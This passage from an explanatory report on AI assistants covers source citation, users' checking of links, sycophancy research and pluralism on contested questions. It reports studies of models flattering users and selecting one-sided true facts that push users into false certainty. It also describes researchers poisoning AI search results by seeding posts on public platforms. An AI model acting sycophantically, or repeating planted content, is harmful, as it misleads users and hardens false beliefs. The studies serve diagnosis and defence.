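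Outside news, assistants cite many more sites. In Allaham and Diakopoulos' audit, the 25 most cited sites received 23.8% of the citations, and 59% of the sites the assistants cited appeared only once. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that the top 200 sites received 32.6% of citations. Concentration also varies by product. Liu, Hong and colleagues collected 17,211 citations from ten Chinese and Western products, and the top 20 sites received between 20.5% and 70.8% of a product's citations.

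Different products also favour different sites. On average, two products' top 20 lists overlapped by the equivalent of about seven sites. People who use several products between them will therefore see more sources than people who all use the same one, but this doesn't help someone who asks only ChatGPT and never sees the BBC.

### Whether users open the links

A link can raise trust in an answer even if nobody opens it. In an online experiment with about 3,000 ratings, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations raised trust no further. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), a comment piece in the trade publication Press Gazette, reports survey evidence that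 trust in an answer also depends on the news brands it cites. If so, citing a respected brand for an unsupported claim could do more harm than citing an obscure one.

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that only 4% of people in 27 markets always or often click from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Press Gazette gives a figure of 42% from the same research, but that covers only people who use chatbots for news. They make up about 10% of respondents, and 42% of 10% is roughly 4% of everyone, so the two figures are consistent.

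In a separate survey, one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The real share may be lower, because people can overstate how much they check, as participants did in the 2023 trial of medical answers.

Developers can't rely on users to find bad citations. In the swimming pool answer, one link in four fails because the page it opens gives no price. If a quarter of readers open one link at random, only about 6% of all readers will land on that page, and some of them won't notice that the price is missing.

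### Choosing what to show

In Liu, Hong and colleagues' audit, Grok gave an average of 52 citations per question and Qwen fewer than seven. Few readers will open 52 pages to check an answer. Long lists can also include pages that the answer never used. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar, Perplexity listed 19 sources but referred to only three. Since readers trust an answer with five links no more than an answer with one, an interface can put the best page beside each claim and list the others separately for readers who want to see how widely the assistant searched.

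**Regions and languages.** About half of the questions in the same audit were in Chinese and half in English, but 96% of the sites that Qwen cited had Chinese titles, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 50% for Perplexity. When a product cites mainly one language, people who read that language can check its sources more easily, but they will miss accounts that exist only in other languages. Showing the original passage with a translation would help them find and check those accounts. The right answer can also vary within a country. Full Fact found that several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied across the UK.

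Local sources aren't necessarily independent. When asked how long Putin had been president, Gemini drew its answer from two Kremlin pages and one Russian embassy page, none of which mentioned that he had changed the constitution to stay in office. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports a similar concern from the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders. An assistant that quotes a government's position should attribute it to that government.

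When sources conflict, an assistant should tell the reader. Suppose one page puts an earthquake's death toll at 1,000 and another, published four days later, puts it at 3,000. The assistant should give the later figure with its date and mention that the count has risen. If the pages are from the same day, it should give both figures and say who made each count. Picking one figure without comment would hide the conflict, and "about 2,000" would be a number that neither source supports. Explaining the conflict takes an extra sentence, but it gives the reader a good reason to be less sure. Assistants often fail to do this. *DeepTRACE* found that both search engines and research agents frequently gave one-sided answers to debated questions, even though the research agents sounded less overconfident.

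**Machine-written pages.** Allaham and Diakopoulos ran a detection program on 19,154 of the pages that the four assistants cited, and it identified about 16% as machine-written. The share was more than a quarter for Copilot and about 7% for ChatGPT. The true figures are probably higher, because the program missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written. If it missed the same proportion of the cited machine-written pages and rarely flagged human writing, the overall share is about 23%.

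Banning whole sites would be crude, because two-thirds of the sites with a flagged page had only one, and some flagged pages were on a US government archive of medical papers. A machine-written page can also be accurate. The greater danger is that five such pages may repeat one model's mistake and look like five independent sources. An assistant could follow a page to its sources and cite those instead, or leave the page out if it names none.

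A reader can find a quotation in seconds by searching the page, whereas checking a paraphrase means reading and judging the passage. But language models alter quotations. In the broadcasters' study, 12% of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes had significant errors in those quotes. Perplexity quoted a union leader as complaining of "drastic pay reductions" when she had said "savage pay cuts". A model can change a word whenever it retypes a quotation, so it is safer for software to copy the passage directly from the page. Onweller and colleagues mention a service from Anthropic that records the exact position of a cited passage in its document. A paraphrase is easier to read and can combine several sources, so it might be sensible to paraphrase in the answer and show the copied passage when the reader selects the link.

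### Publishers, manipulation and speed

Publishers have reasons to keep their work out of AI answers. IPPR reports that people are about half as likely to click on a news link when Google shows an AI Overview. In a BBC survey, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. Some publishers therefore block AI companies, while others, including the *Guardian*, sell them licences. IPPR says blocking partly explains why the BBC is absent from ChatGPT, but blocking doesn't always work, and Perplexity cited the BBC anyway. If the AI companies that can afford licences sign only with the largest outlets, users will hear mostly from those outlets. IPPR proposes collective licences that include smaller publishers, which would make answers more varied and bring publishers more money.

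AI products that draw on a wide range of sites are easier to manipulate. Liu, Hong and colleagues invented a concept that appeared nowhere on the web, wrote posts about it on public platforms, and found that eight of the ten AI products they tested cited the posts within seven days. They also paid $14 to a company that sells visibility in AI answers. The company published 13 posts about a made-up research topic, and one product cited them within an hour. An invented topic is the easiest case because a search finds nothing else about it. The experiments don't show that a few posts could change an answer about vaccines.

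Restricting an assistant to sites it already cites often would not solve this, because a new user could fairly easily open an account and post on 15 of 22 publishing platforms connected to frequently or widely cited sites. Where posts appeared mattered more than how many there were. Single articles on favoured platforms appeared in answers sooner than articles on less favoured ones, while 40 posts on the researchers' own website went uncited for a week. A developer could instead judge the author and the page, and require a second, independent source for any claim that appears only in recent posts. That rule would also exclude some true reports from the first people to notice something.

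A developer can also have a second model check the answer against every cited page before the user sees it. This means reading four more pages for the swimming pool answer and can mean reading hundreds for a research report, so the user waits longer and the company pays more. The developer must then decide what to do with claims that fail the check. Deleting the claims about the price and the residents' opposition would raise both precision and recall to 100%. But the residents may well have opposed the closure even if the assistant couldn't find a page that reported it, and without that claim the answer would give only the council's side. Keeping the claim with a note that the assistant found no source for it lowers recall but gives the reader more information.

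## Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a shift in a model's answer towards what the user believes or wants to hear, without evidence that warrants the shift. For example, the model may change its answer about a treaty's date because the user writes "I think the treaty dates from 1658, is that right?" Sycophancy can harm calibration by making users surer of a claim for no good reason, and it can harm diversity by showing them only the arguments for their own side. The loss of diversity is easy to miss across a population. If half the users favour one explanation and half another, a sycophantic assistant will produce both, so its answers will look varied even though no user sees the rival view.

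### When an answer should change

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model puts the odds at 4 to 1 for A, or 80%. The user says she thinks the answer is B. If people like her are right about such questions 60% of the time, her opinion multiplies the odds for B by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The model's confidence in A should fall to 4/(4 + 1.5), or 73%, so it should still answer A, and switching to B would be sycophancy. If she instead reports a test result that is ten times as likely when B is true, the odds become 4 to 10, and the model should switch to B with 71% confidence.

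*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that whether a model is justified in changing its answer depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be right, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless guess can be correct. The paper leaves open how much weight a model should give to signals that fall between good evidence and none, such as a user's claim to be an expert.

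The evidence users give a model can be false. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes a study in which models agreed with users more often when the prompt included evidence. That helps when the user is right, but otherwise it can lead the model to repeat her false belief, so the researchers recommend that models verify the evidence independently.

Many tests of sycophancy measure how often a model abandons a right answer after the user suggests a wrong one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) points out that this rate depends on both how much the suggestion influences the model and how firmly the model held its answer. The paper measures firmness as the difference between the log-probabilities of the model's answer and the suggested one. If a model initially gives its own answer 90% and the user's 5%,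 its lead is ln 18, or 2.9. If another model gives them 60% and 30%, its lead is ln 2, or 0.7. A remark that reduces each lead by 2 changes only the second model's answer, although it influences both models equally.

In these tests, the training that follows text prediction made this lead about two to twenty times as large, usually with little change in accuracy. A model that rarely switches its answer may therefore be overconfident, and it is also harder to correct when it is wrong.

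Other tests cover opinions, feedback on the user's work and personal advice, where there may be no right answer. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that these kinds of agreement share a mechanism with deferring to the user on facts, so a developer who reduces one kind can't assume that the others will fall too.

### How well-chosen examples mislead

An assistant can reinforce a false belief without stating anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that this can happen even when a user reasons perfectly from the examples she receives, if she is wrong about how the assistant picks them.

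Suppose a user is trying to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Her guess is false and allows 10 sets, while the true rule allows 100, including those 10. She assumes that the assistant picks examples at random from the sets the true rule allows, but it picks ones that fit her guess. She therefore thinks each example had a 1 in 10 chance of being picked if her guess is right and a 1 in 100 chance under the true rule, so each one multiplies the odds for her guess by 10. Three examples multiply the odds by 1,000, which would take her from even odds to 99.9% sure of a false rule, or from 1% to 91%.

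Random examples would have shown her that her rule was wrong. Each one has a 90% chance of breaking the rule, and a single exception refutes it, so the chance that three examples all fit it is only 0.1%.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that the average belief of many such users doesn't change. Suppose the initial evidence gives the false rule a probability of 70%, and 70% of users tell the assistant the false rule while 30% tell it the true one. Over long conversations, about 70% of users will become nearly certain of the false rule and about 30% nearly certain of the true one. The average confidence in the false rule is still 70%, but hardly any users remain in doubt.

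To test the theory, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of a classic psychology game. Everyone first saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 then gave them two more sets of three numbers, and they updated their guess after each. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "each number is 2 more than the last".

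| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |

With the default chatbot, 94% of people finished with a wrong rule, and on average they were slightly more confident than at the start. Most people who saw random examples also failed to find the rule, but their confidence fell steeply, as it should have. Another group used a chatbot instructed to praise their thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule. That is no worse than with the default chatbot, so the choice of examples probably mattered more here than flattery.

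The difference between confirming and contradicting examples was statistically reliable for confidence but not for discovery. People dropped out of the random group more often before giving a final rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the confirming group), which may have distorted that group's confidence figure. The game is also abstract, and nobody had a stake in a particular rule.

### When every fact is true

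Checking facts doesn't remove the problem. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) simulates a user who is unsure about something, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the assistant receives two new pieces of evidence and reports one of them. Each piece has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.

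Suppose an assistant sees two independent pieces of evidence, each with a 40% chance of supporting a user's false belief, and truthfully reports one of them. An impartial assistant picks at random, so the user hears support for the false belief 40% of the time. A sycophantic assistant can report support whenever at least one piece provides it, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. If the user thinks the assistant is impartial, each supporting report multiplies her odds on the false belief by 1.5, and each opposing report divides them by 1.5. If she started at even odds and kept voicing the false belief to the sycophantic assistant, she would be 99% sure of it after about 40 rounds on average.

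Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became 99% confident in the false claim. When every reply was sycophantic and the assistant invented supporting evidence when necessary, half of the users did. Restricting the assistant to true reports lowered the rate. But even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, more users reached that level of confidence than with an impartial assistant.

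Warning users also helped but did not solve the problem. In another set of simulations, the user knew that the assistant might be sycophantic and estimated from its replies how often it was, and she was misled far less often. When the assistant invented evidence, very frequent sycophancy did less harm than moderate sycophancy because she could detect it. Selected true facts misled her more often than invented ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

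These simulated users have no source of information except the assistant, which makes them easier to mislead than someone who can ask a doctor.

### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that eleven leading models giving advice about personal life affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models affirmed the writer's actions 51% of the time.

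The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Those who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

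In the other two experiments, people read a reply about an imagined conflict. Sycophantic replies had much the same effect on their judgement whether the tone was warm or neutral, and whether the researchers said the reply came from a person or an AI. In an exploratory analysis, sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four models. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, whereas validation made the conversations more enjoyable. People regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing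 ones as highly biased.

Both studies compared agreement with disagreement, so they don't show what effect an ordinary assistant has compared with no assistant. In Cheng's experiments, the difference may be due as much to critical replies softening people's positions as to endorsing replies hardening them. The experiments had no neutral condition because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) notes that in Rathje's study, standard models had no effect on political attitudes, and only more explicitly sycophantic or anti-sycophantic models sometimes did.

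### An experiment that found the opposite

Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with no advice. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares, how much money to send to a stranger, or what tax someone owes. They first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot before some decisions and with a more sycophantic one before others, and had no chat before the rest.

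The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. The gap between them narrowed at least fairly clearly in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened in one. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap narrowed less but was no wider than without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that AI advice would push people further apart.

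Biased advice can bring people's beliefs closer together if they allow for the bias. Suppose an assistant supports a user's leaning 80% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Two users favor opposite answers to a question with two possible answers, each with 60% confidence, so they are 20 percentage points apart on the chance that a given answer is right. A user who knows the assistant's rates of support gives less weight to support, which raises her confidence to 67%, than to an objection, which lowers it to 43%. Since the assistant objects more often to the user who is wrong, the average gap narrows to 19 points.

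Suppose instead that both users think the assistant would support a wrong leaning only 20% of the time. Support then raises their confidence to 86%, and the average gap widens to 36 points. The same assistant therefore widens the gap between users who trust its support, although it narrows the gap between wary users. Conlon and Schwardmann offer a similar explanation, and some of their results fit it. Choices converged less among people who used AI less than once a week, who presumably know less about how it behaves.

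The chats also conveyed useful information. They improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. Choices converged more when the chatbot gave more facts and more opposing arguments. Longer chats did not produce more convergence, so extra time to think probably doesn't explain it.

This study is the best evidence on whether ordinary assistants make everyday decisions more extreme, because it covers many tasks and includes a group without advice. It is consistent with the rule-discovery experiment, where every group had a chatbot and the group with the default chatbot did worse than the group given random examples, because an ordinary assistant could easily be better than no advice and worse than an impartial source. The result may not extend to a quarrel with a sister or to weeks of conversation about a conspiracy, since the chats were short and few of the tasks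 involved beliefs people cared about.

Convergence isn't always an improvement. It was about as strong on matters of taste or values as on questions with a right answer. If people who would have kept their money and people who would have given it away both move towards the middle, they may have considered arguments they had neglected, or a single assistant may have made their choices less diverse.

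The two lines of work also found different user preferences. Cheng's participants preferred the sycophantic model to a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like about as much agreement as current products give. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their study to 102 other models, those models were on average about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

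### Where sycophancy comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that raters reward it. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic response (recounted in Yang, Zehr and colleagues, *Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026). Preference training amplifies modest majorities, so even a slight preference for agreement could make a model strongly inclined to agree.

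The best-known example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was excessively flattering, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

Yang and colleagues tested the usual explanation on three small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The pushback test measures how often a model abandons a right answer when the user objects. The opinion test measures how often it sides with the user's stated view, where 50% would be neutral. The advice test averages several signs of excessive support, such as accepting a doubtful premise.

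| Test | Model | Text prediction only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
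| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later rise was 11.7 points on the opinion test, when Olmo 3 went through correctness-reward training.

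Yang and colleagues then looked for the source of this agreement in the training data. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing from disagreeing answers, and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. Fine-tuning and preference examples scored about the same on average in two of the three models, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all from fine-tuning. Datasets built around invented characters tended to score high.

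This evidence weakens the case that the preference-training stage causes sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out that raters' preferences contribute. Larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so raters' preferences could have entered through those examples. In all three model families, the chosen responses in the preference data also scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones.

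Yao and colleagues offer a reason why studies disagree about the origin of deference. They tested 13 versions of five open model families, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and found two kinds of deference with different origins. When a claim appears in the prompt beside the question, even base models shift towards it, and they shift further if it comes from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training changes the size of these effects but rarely their order. In ten comparisons between sources or wordings, repeated across datasets and model families, the same source or wording had the larger effect in both the base and final models in 196 of 200 cases. Part of the effect isn't deference, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

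Supervised fine-tuning was enough to make models give in when a user disputed a right answer. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that Yao and colleagues could measure mostly kept their right answers, while all the later versions gave them up more often. If the user named another answer, the later versions switched on 61 to 100% of the questions they had got right, and most switched almost as readily when they had been nearly certain as when they had been unsure. Later preference training reduced this behaviour in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3.

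The high pushback scores of base models in the table seem to conflict with this. One likely reason is that Yang's test followed plain objections with justifications and citations, which a base model may treat as evidence. The choice of test also matters for preference training. Yang's pushback score for Olmo 3 rose only slightly at that stage, whereas *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found a doubling. A developer who wants to prevent sycophancy therefore has to check each training stage with more than one test, and can't rely only on choosing the right raters.

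### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model not to defer to the user. Shapira and colleagues warn that this may also make the model less responsive to good evidence, because deference to users seems to be part of a general tendency to revise answers in response to the prompt.

In one experiment, four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, answered questions that came with a claim that a wrong answer was correct. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which suggests that it wasn't agreeing just to please its audience.

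In a further test, half the suggestions corrected answers the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestions 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 therefore ignored most suggestions from either source, a weakness that would be missed by a test of sycophancy alone, on which it looks much better than Sonnet 5.

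Instructions against sycophancy lowered both figures, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. Steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs, also lowered both. Shapira and colleagues also removed 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, from each of two open models. The models then deferred less to users and kept most of their general abilities, but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

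Whether such a remedy helps depends on how often users are right. Suppose a model adopts 80% of users' false suggestions and 96% of true corrections from good sources, and an instruction lowers these rates to 20% and 50%. If half of the messages are true corrections and the rest are false suggestions, the share of right answers rises from 58% to 65%. If four in five are true corrections, it falls from 81% to 56%. A test containing only false suggestions would show an improvement from 20% to 80% in both cases.

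Yao and colleagues say developers should aim for a model that keeps a firmly held answer when the user merely objects, trusts a credible source more than a discredited one, and changes its answer more easily when it was unsure. No model they tested had all three properties, but each appeared in at least one, so they may be compatible.

Developers can also change which evidence an assistant offers. In the rule-discovery game, random examples worked better than ones chosen to contradict the user, so an assistant may help more by picking evidence without regard to the user's guess than by arguing with her. The same applies to search. Batista and Griffiths cite research showing that people who suspect caffeine is harmful tend to search for its "health risks". An assistant that writes its own queries could search for "caffeine health effects" instead.

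Making an assistant less friendly is a poor substitute for making it agree less with the user. Cheng and colleagues found that a neutral tone didn't reduce the effect of agreement on people's judgement, and Rathje and colleagues traced the change in attitudes to one-sided facts, not to validation. An assistant could therefore acknowledge that a quarrel was upsetting and still explain how the other person might see it.

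### Memory and personalization

Some assistants keep a profile of each user or refer back to earlier conversations. *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, a news article from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, reports that condensing information about the user into a profile increased agreement the most. Random text from artificial conversations that contained nothing about the user also made some models more agreeable, so the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. Agreement did not increase in every case, and the effect depended on the context.

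A user's profile can contain good reasons to change an answer. If she is allergic to penicillin, the assistant should recommend a different antibiotic, and if she is a nurse, it can explain the choice in more technical terms. But her belief that antibiotics cure colds should not change what it tells her about colds. A developer could let the assistant use stored facts about her circumstances but withhold her stored opinions when it answers factual questions. This would limit the damage from a mistaken guess she made weeks ago and has since forgotten.

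That separation won't help if a longer context alone makes the model more agreeable. To test this, a developer can ask the same questions with an empty memory, with a real profile, and with unrelated text of the same length as the profile. If the unrelated text raises agreement as much as the profile does, deleting opinions from the profile will achieve little, and starting a new conversation for an important question may work better. The test should include questions where the profile ought to change the answer, because otherwise a model that ignored the penicillin allergy would score well for independence.

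## Answering questions on which people disagree

An assistant that never defers to the user's opinion must still decide how to answer questions on which other people disagree. People disagree about whether humans are warming the climate, whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and whether abortion should be legal, but these questions call for different kinds of answers.

### Sorting the question

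An assistant can start by asking whether two people who agreed on all the facts could still reasonably disagree. If they could, part of the question is about values, which the assistant should separate from the rest. For the factual part, it should ask whether the people who have studied the evidence largely agree, for reasons that others can check. If they do, the evidence settles the matter. Otherwise it is open. Disagreement among the general public doesn't make a factual question open, because many people may reject a finding that hardly any specialist doubts.

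Scientists have settled the question of whether humans are causing the current warming of the climate. An assistant that is asked this should say yes in the first sentence and give the main evidence. If the user suggests that the sun is responsible, the assistant should explain that idea fairly and say why it is wrong.

Economists disagree about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. An assistant asked about this should say so and explain why. Studies that compare different places or groups of workers reach different results, and the effect probably depends on the size of the increase and on what local employers already pay. The assistant can still give its best estimate, say how confident it is, and describe the evidence that would change that estimate.

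People disagree about whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate largely because their values differ. Researchers can estimate how many birds a pause would save and how much less electricity the turbines would generate, but they can't measure how much extra carbon dioxide a bird's life is worth. A good answer gives the estimates, describes each position in words its supporters would accept, and explains which priorities lead to which decision. A percentage such as "70% likely that the turbines should pause" would be out of place because there is no outcome to check it against.

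Many political questions combine measurable facts, uncertain predictions and value judgments. Whether a government should cancel student debt, for example, depends on who holds the debt, how cancellation would affect future fees, and what is fair to people who have already repaid. In one answer, an AI system can cite statistics to say firmly who holds the debt, say that the effect on fees is uncertain, and leave the question of fairness open.

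### False balance and false consensus

An answer creates false balance if it makes a view look better supported than it is, usually by giving it equal space. It creates false consensus if it treats a question as settled when experts or citizens still have good reason to disagree about it.

On factual questions, false balance and false consensus both damage calibration. Suppose the evidence gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, but an answer with one paragraph for each side leaves the reader at 50%. Her expected Brier score is worse by (0.98 − 0.5)², or 0.23. If the evidence gives another claim a 60% chance and a one-sided answer leaves her at 95%, her expected score is worse by 0.12. False balance increases the diversity of views by adding one that isn't defensible, while false consensus reduces it by removing defensible views.

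*Advising or Convincing?* (2026), a study of how models steer advice towards their own opinions, contains an example of false consensus. Asked whether governments should cancel student debt at scale, Grok 4.6 answered no both to a user who favoured cancellation and to one who opposed it. Both times it called cancellation "a poorly targeted transfer". These answers would pass a test for sycophancy, because the user's opinion made no difference, but they gave both users only one side of a live dispute.

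In another example from the study, Claude Sonnet 5 pushed back when a user leaned towards secretly using a competitor's confidential information. Its reply scored +4.0 for leaning towards the model's own side, the same as Grok's. But the score measures only how far a model leans, not whether it should, and Claude's reply is much easier to defend because few people would approve of the user's plan on reflection.

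An answer can also suggest a false consensus by omission. TU Dortmund's *New study on ChatGPT's climate narrative* describes work by Bernd Sommer and Sarah von Querfurth, who analysed stories about climate change written by ChatGPT. The stories agreed with the scientific consensus but covered only certain aspects of current debates. A reader could learn that humans are warming the planet but wrongly conclude that people agree on what to do about it.

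### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to reflect a range of views:

- Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that a society treats as acceptable.
- Steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a particular perspective on request.
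- Distributional pluralism means giving answers in the same proportions as a chosen population would.

Suppose 60% of a country supports a policy, 30% opposes it and 10% wants a third option. An Overton-pluralistic assistant describes all three positions to every user. A steerable one argues for the third option if a user asks it to. A distributional one gives each user a single position, chosen with probability equal to its public support, so 10% of users hear only about the third option.

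Overton pluralism suits open questions and disputes over values. It also works for settled questions if evidence determines which answers count as reasonable, because only one answer then qualifies. Social acceptability is a poor guide here, since a society can treat a false claim as respectable.

Steerable pluralism suits a student preparing for a debate, or an organisation that wants a model to apply its own policy. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) warns that a model applying a policy can reach the right decisions without following the policy's reasoning. In one domain, models were about equally accurate even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the intended process.

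Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting how people will answer a survey, but it is a bad way to give advice because the model would repeat popular misconceptions as often as people hold them.

Later training appears to move models from the distributional form towards the Overton form. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, which analysed older models, found that tuned models gave longer answers, each combining what a base model would have spread over several answers.

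### What tests of pluralism found

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu et al., 2026) measures Overton pluralism, the share of opinion groups whose views an answer represents. A representative sample of 1,208 Americans rated how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their own views. The researchers sorted participants into opinion groups by their ratings and counted a group as covered if its average rating of the answer passed 4. For example, if five groups give an answer average ratings of 4.5, 4.2, 3.6, 3.1 and 2.4, the answer covers two of the five and scores 0.4.

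The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 the highest. By the groups' own judgement, a typical answer therefore failed to represent about six groups in ten. Cautious, centrist answers don't seem to solve this. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) notes that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation between this score and political neutrality.

A perfect coverage score isn't always desirable, because if one group believes a falsehood, an answer can cover that group only by presenting the falsehood as reasonable. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers should measure coverage together with validity. It adds that the list of views depends on who proposed them and who judged them defensible. It also recommends checking automated judges against human judgments, especially on views the automated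 judge rarely encounters.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's free-form replies to a question into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer includes, rather than asking for ratings. Answers included fewer of these claims when the prompt revealed what the user believed, so sycophancy narrows the range of views in a single answer.

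Language models can cover the topics people discuss more easily than the range of perspectives people hold. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared reviews written by models with reviews written by people. When Gemini 2.5 wrote as a series of different characters, its reviews covered 98% of the topics in the human reviews, in similar proportions. All the models covered far fewer of the perspectives. Assigning characters worked better than raising the sampling temperature, but it takes many answers to produce a range of perspectives this way. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to give several perspectives in each answer. An earlier method needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their views.

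*POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) studied steerable pluralism by mapping which political positions models would argue for. Most models took left-leaning, liberal positions by default. Most would argue for more extreme versions of their default, but would not or could not argue for authoritarian views of the left or right, or for economically right-wing, socially liberal views. Successive Llama models covered more of the map, up to 50%. A student using one of the narrower models could get help with only some sides of a debate.

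Tests of distributional pluralism compare a model's answers with survey responses. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses 28,763 pairs of a country and a question, each with the share of respondents who chose each option. One subset covers health and the environment. A model that matched the public's answers to these questions could help someone plan a vaccination campaign.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

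OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, combines fixed rules with defaults that users and developers can override. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in an early 2025 version. By default, the assistant should "assume an objective point of view" and be willing to present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. Another rule forbids helping with targeted political manipulation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for false balance because an assistant asked "Why do vaccines cause autism?" should say that vaccines don't cause autism.

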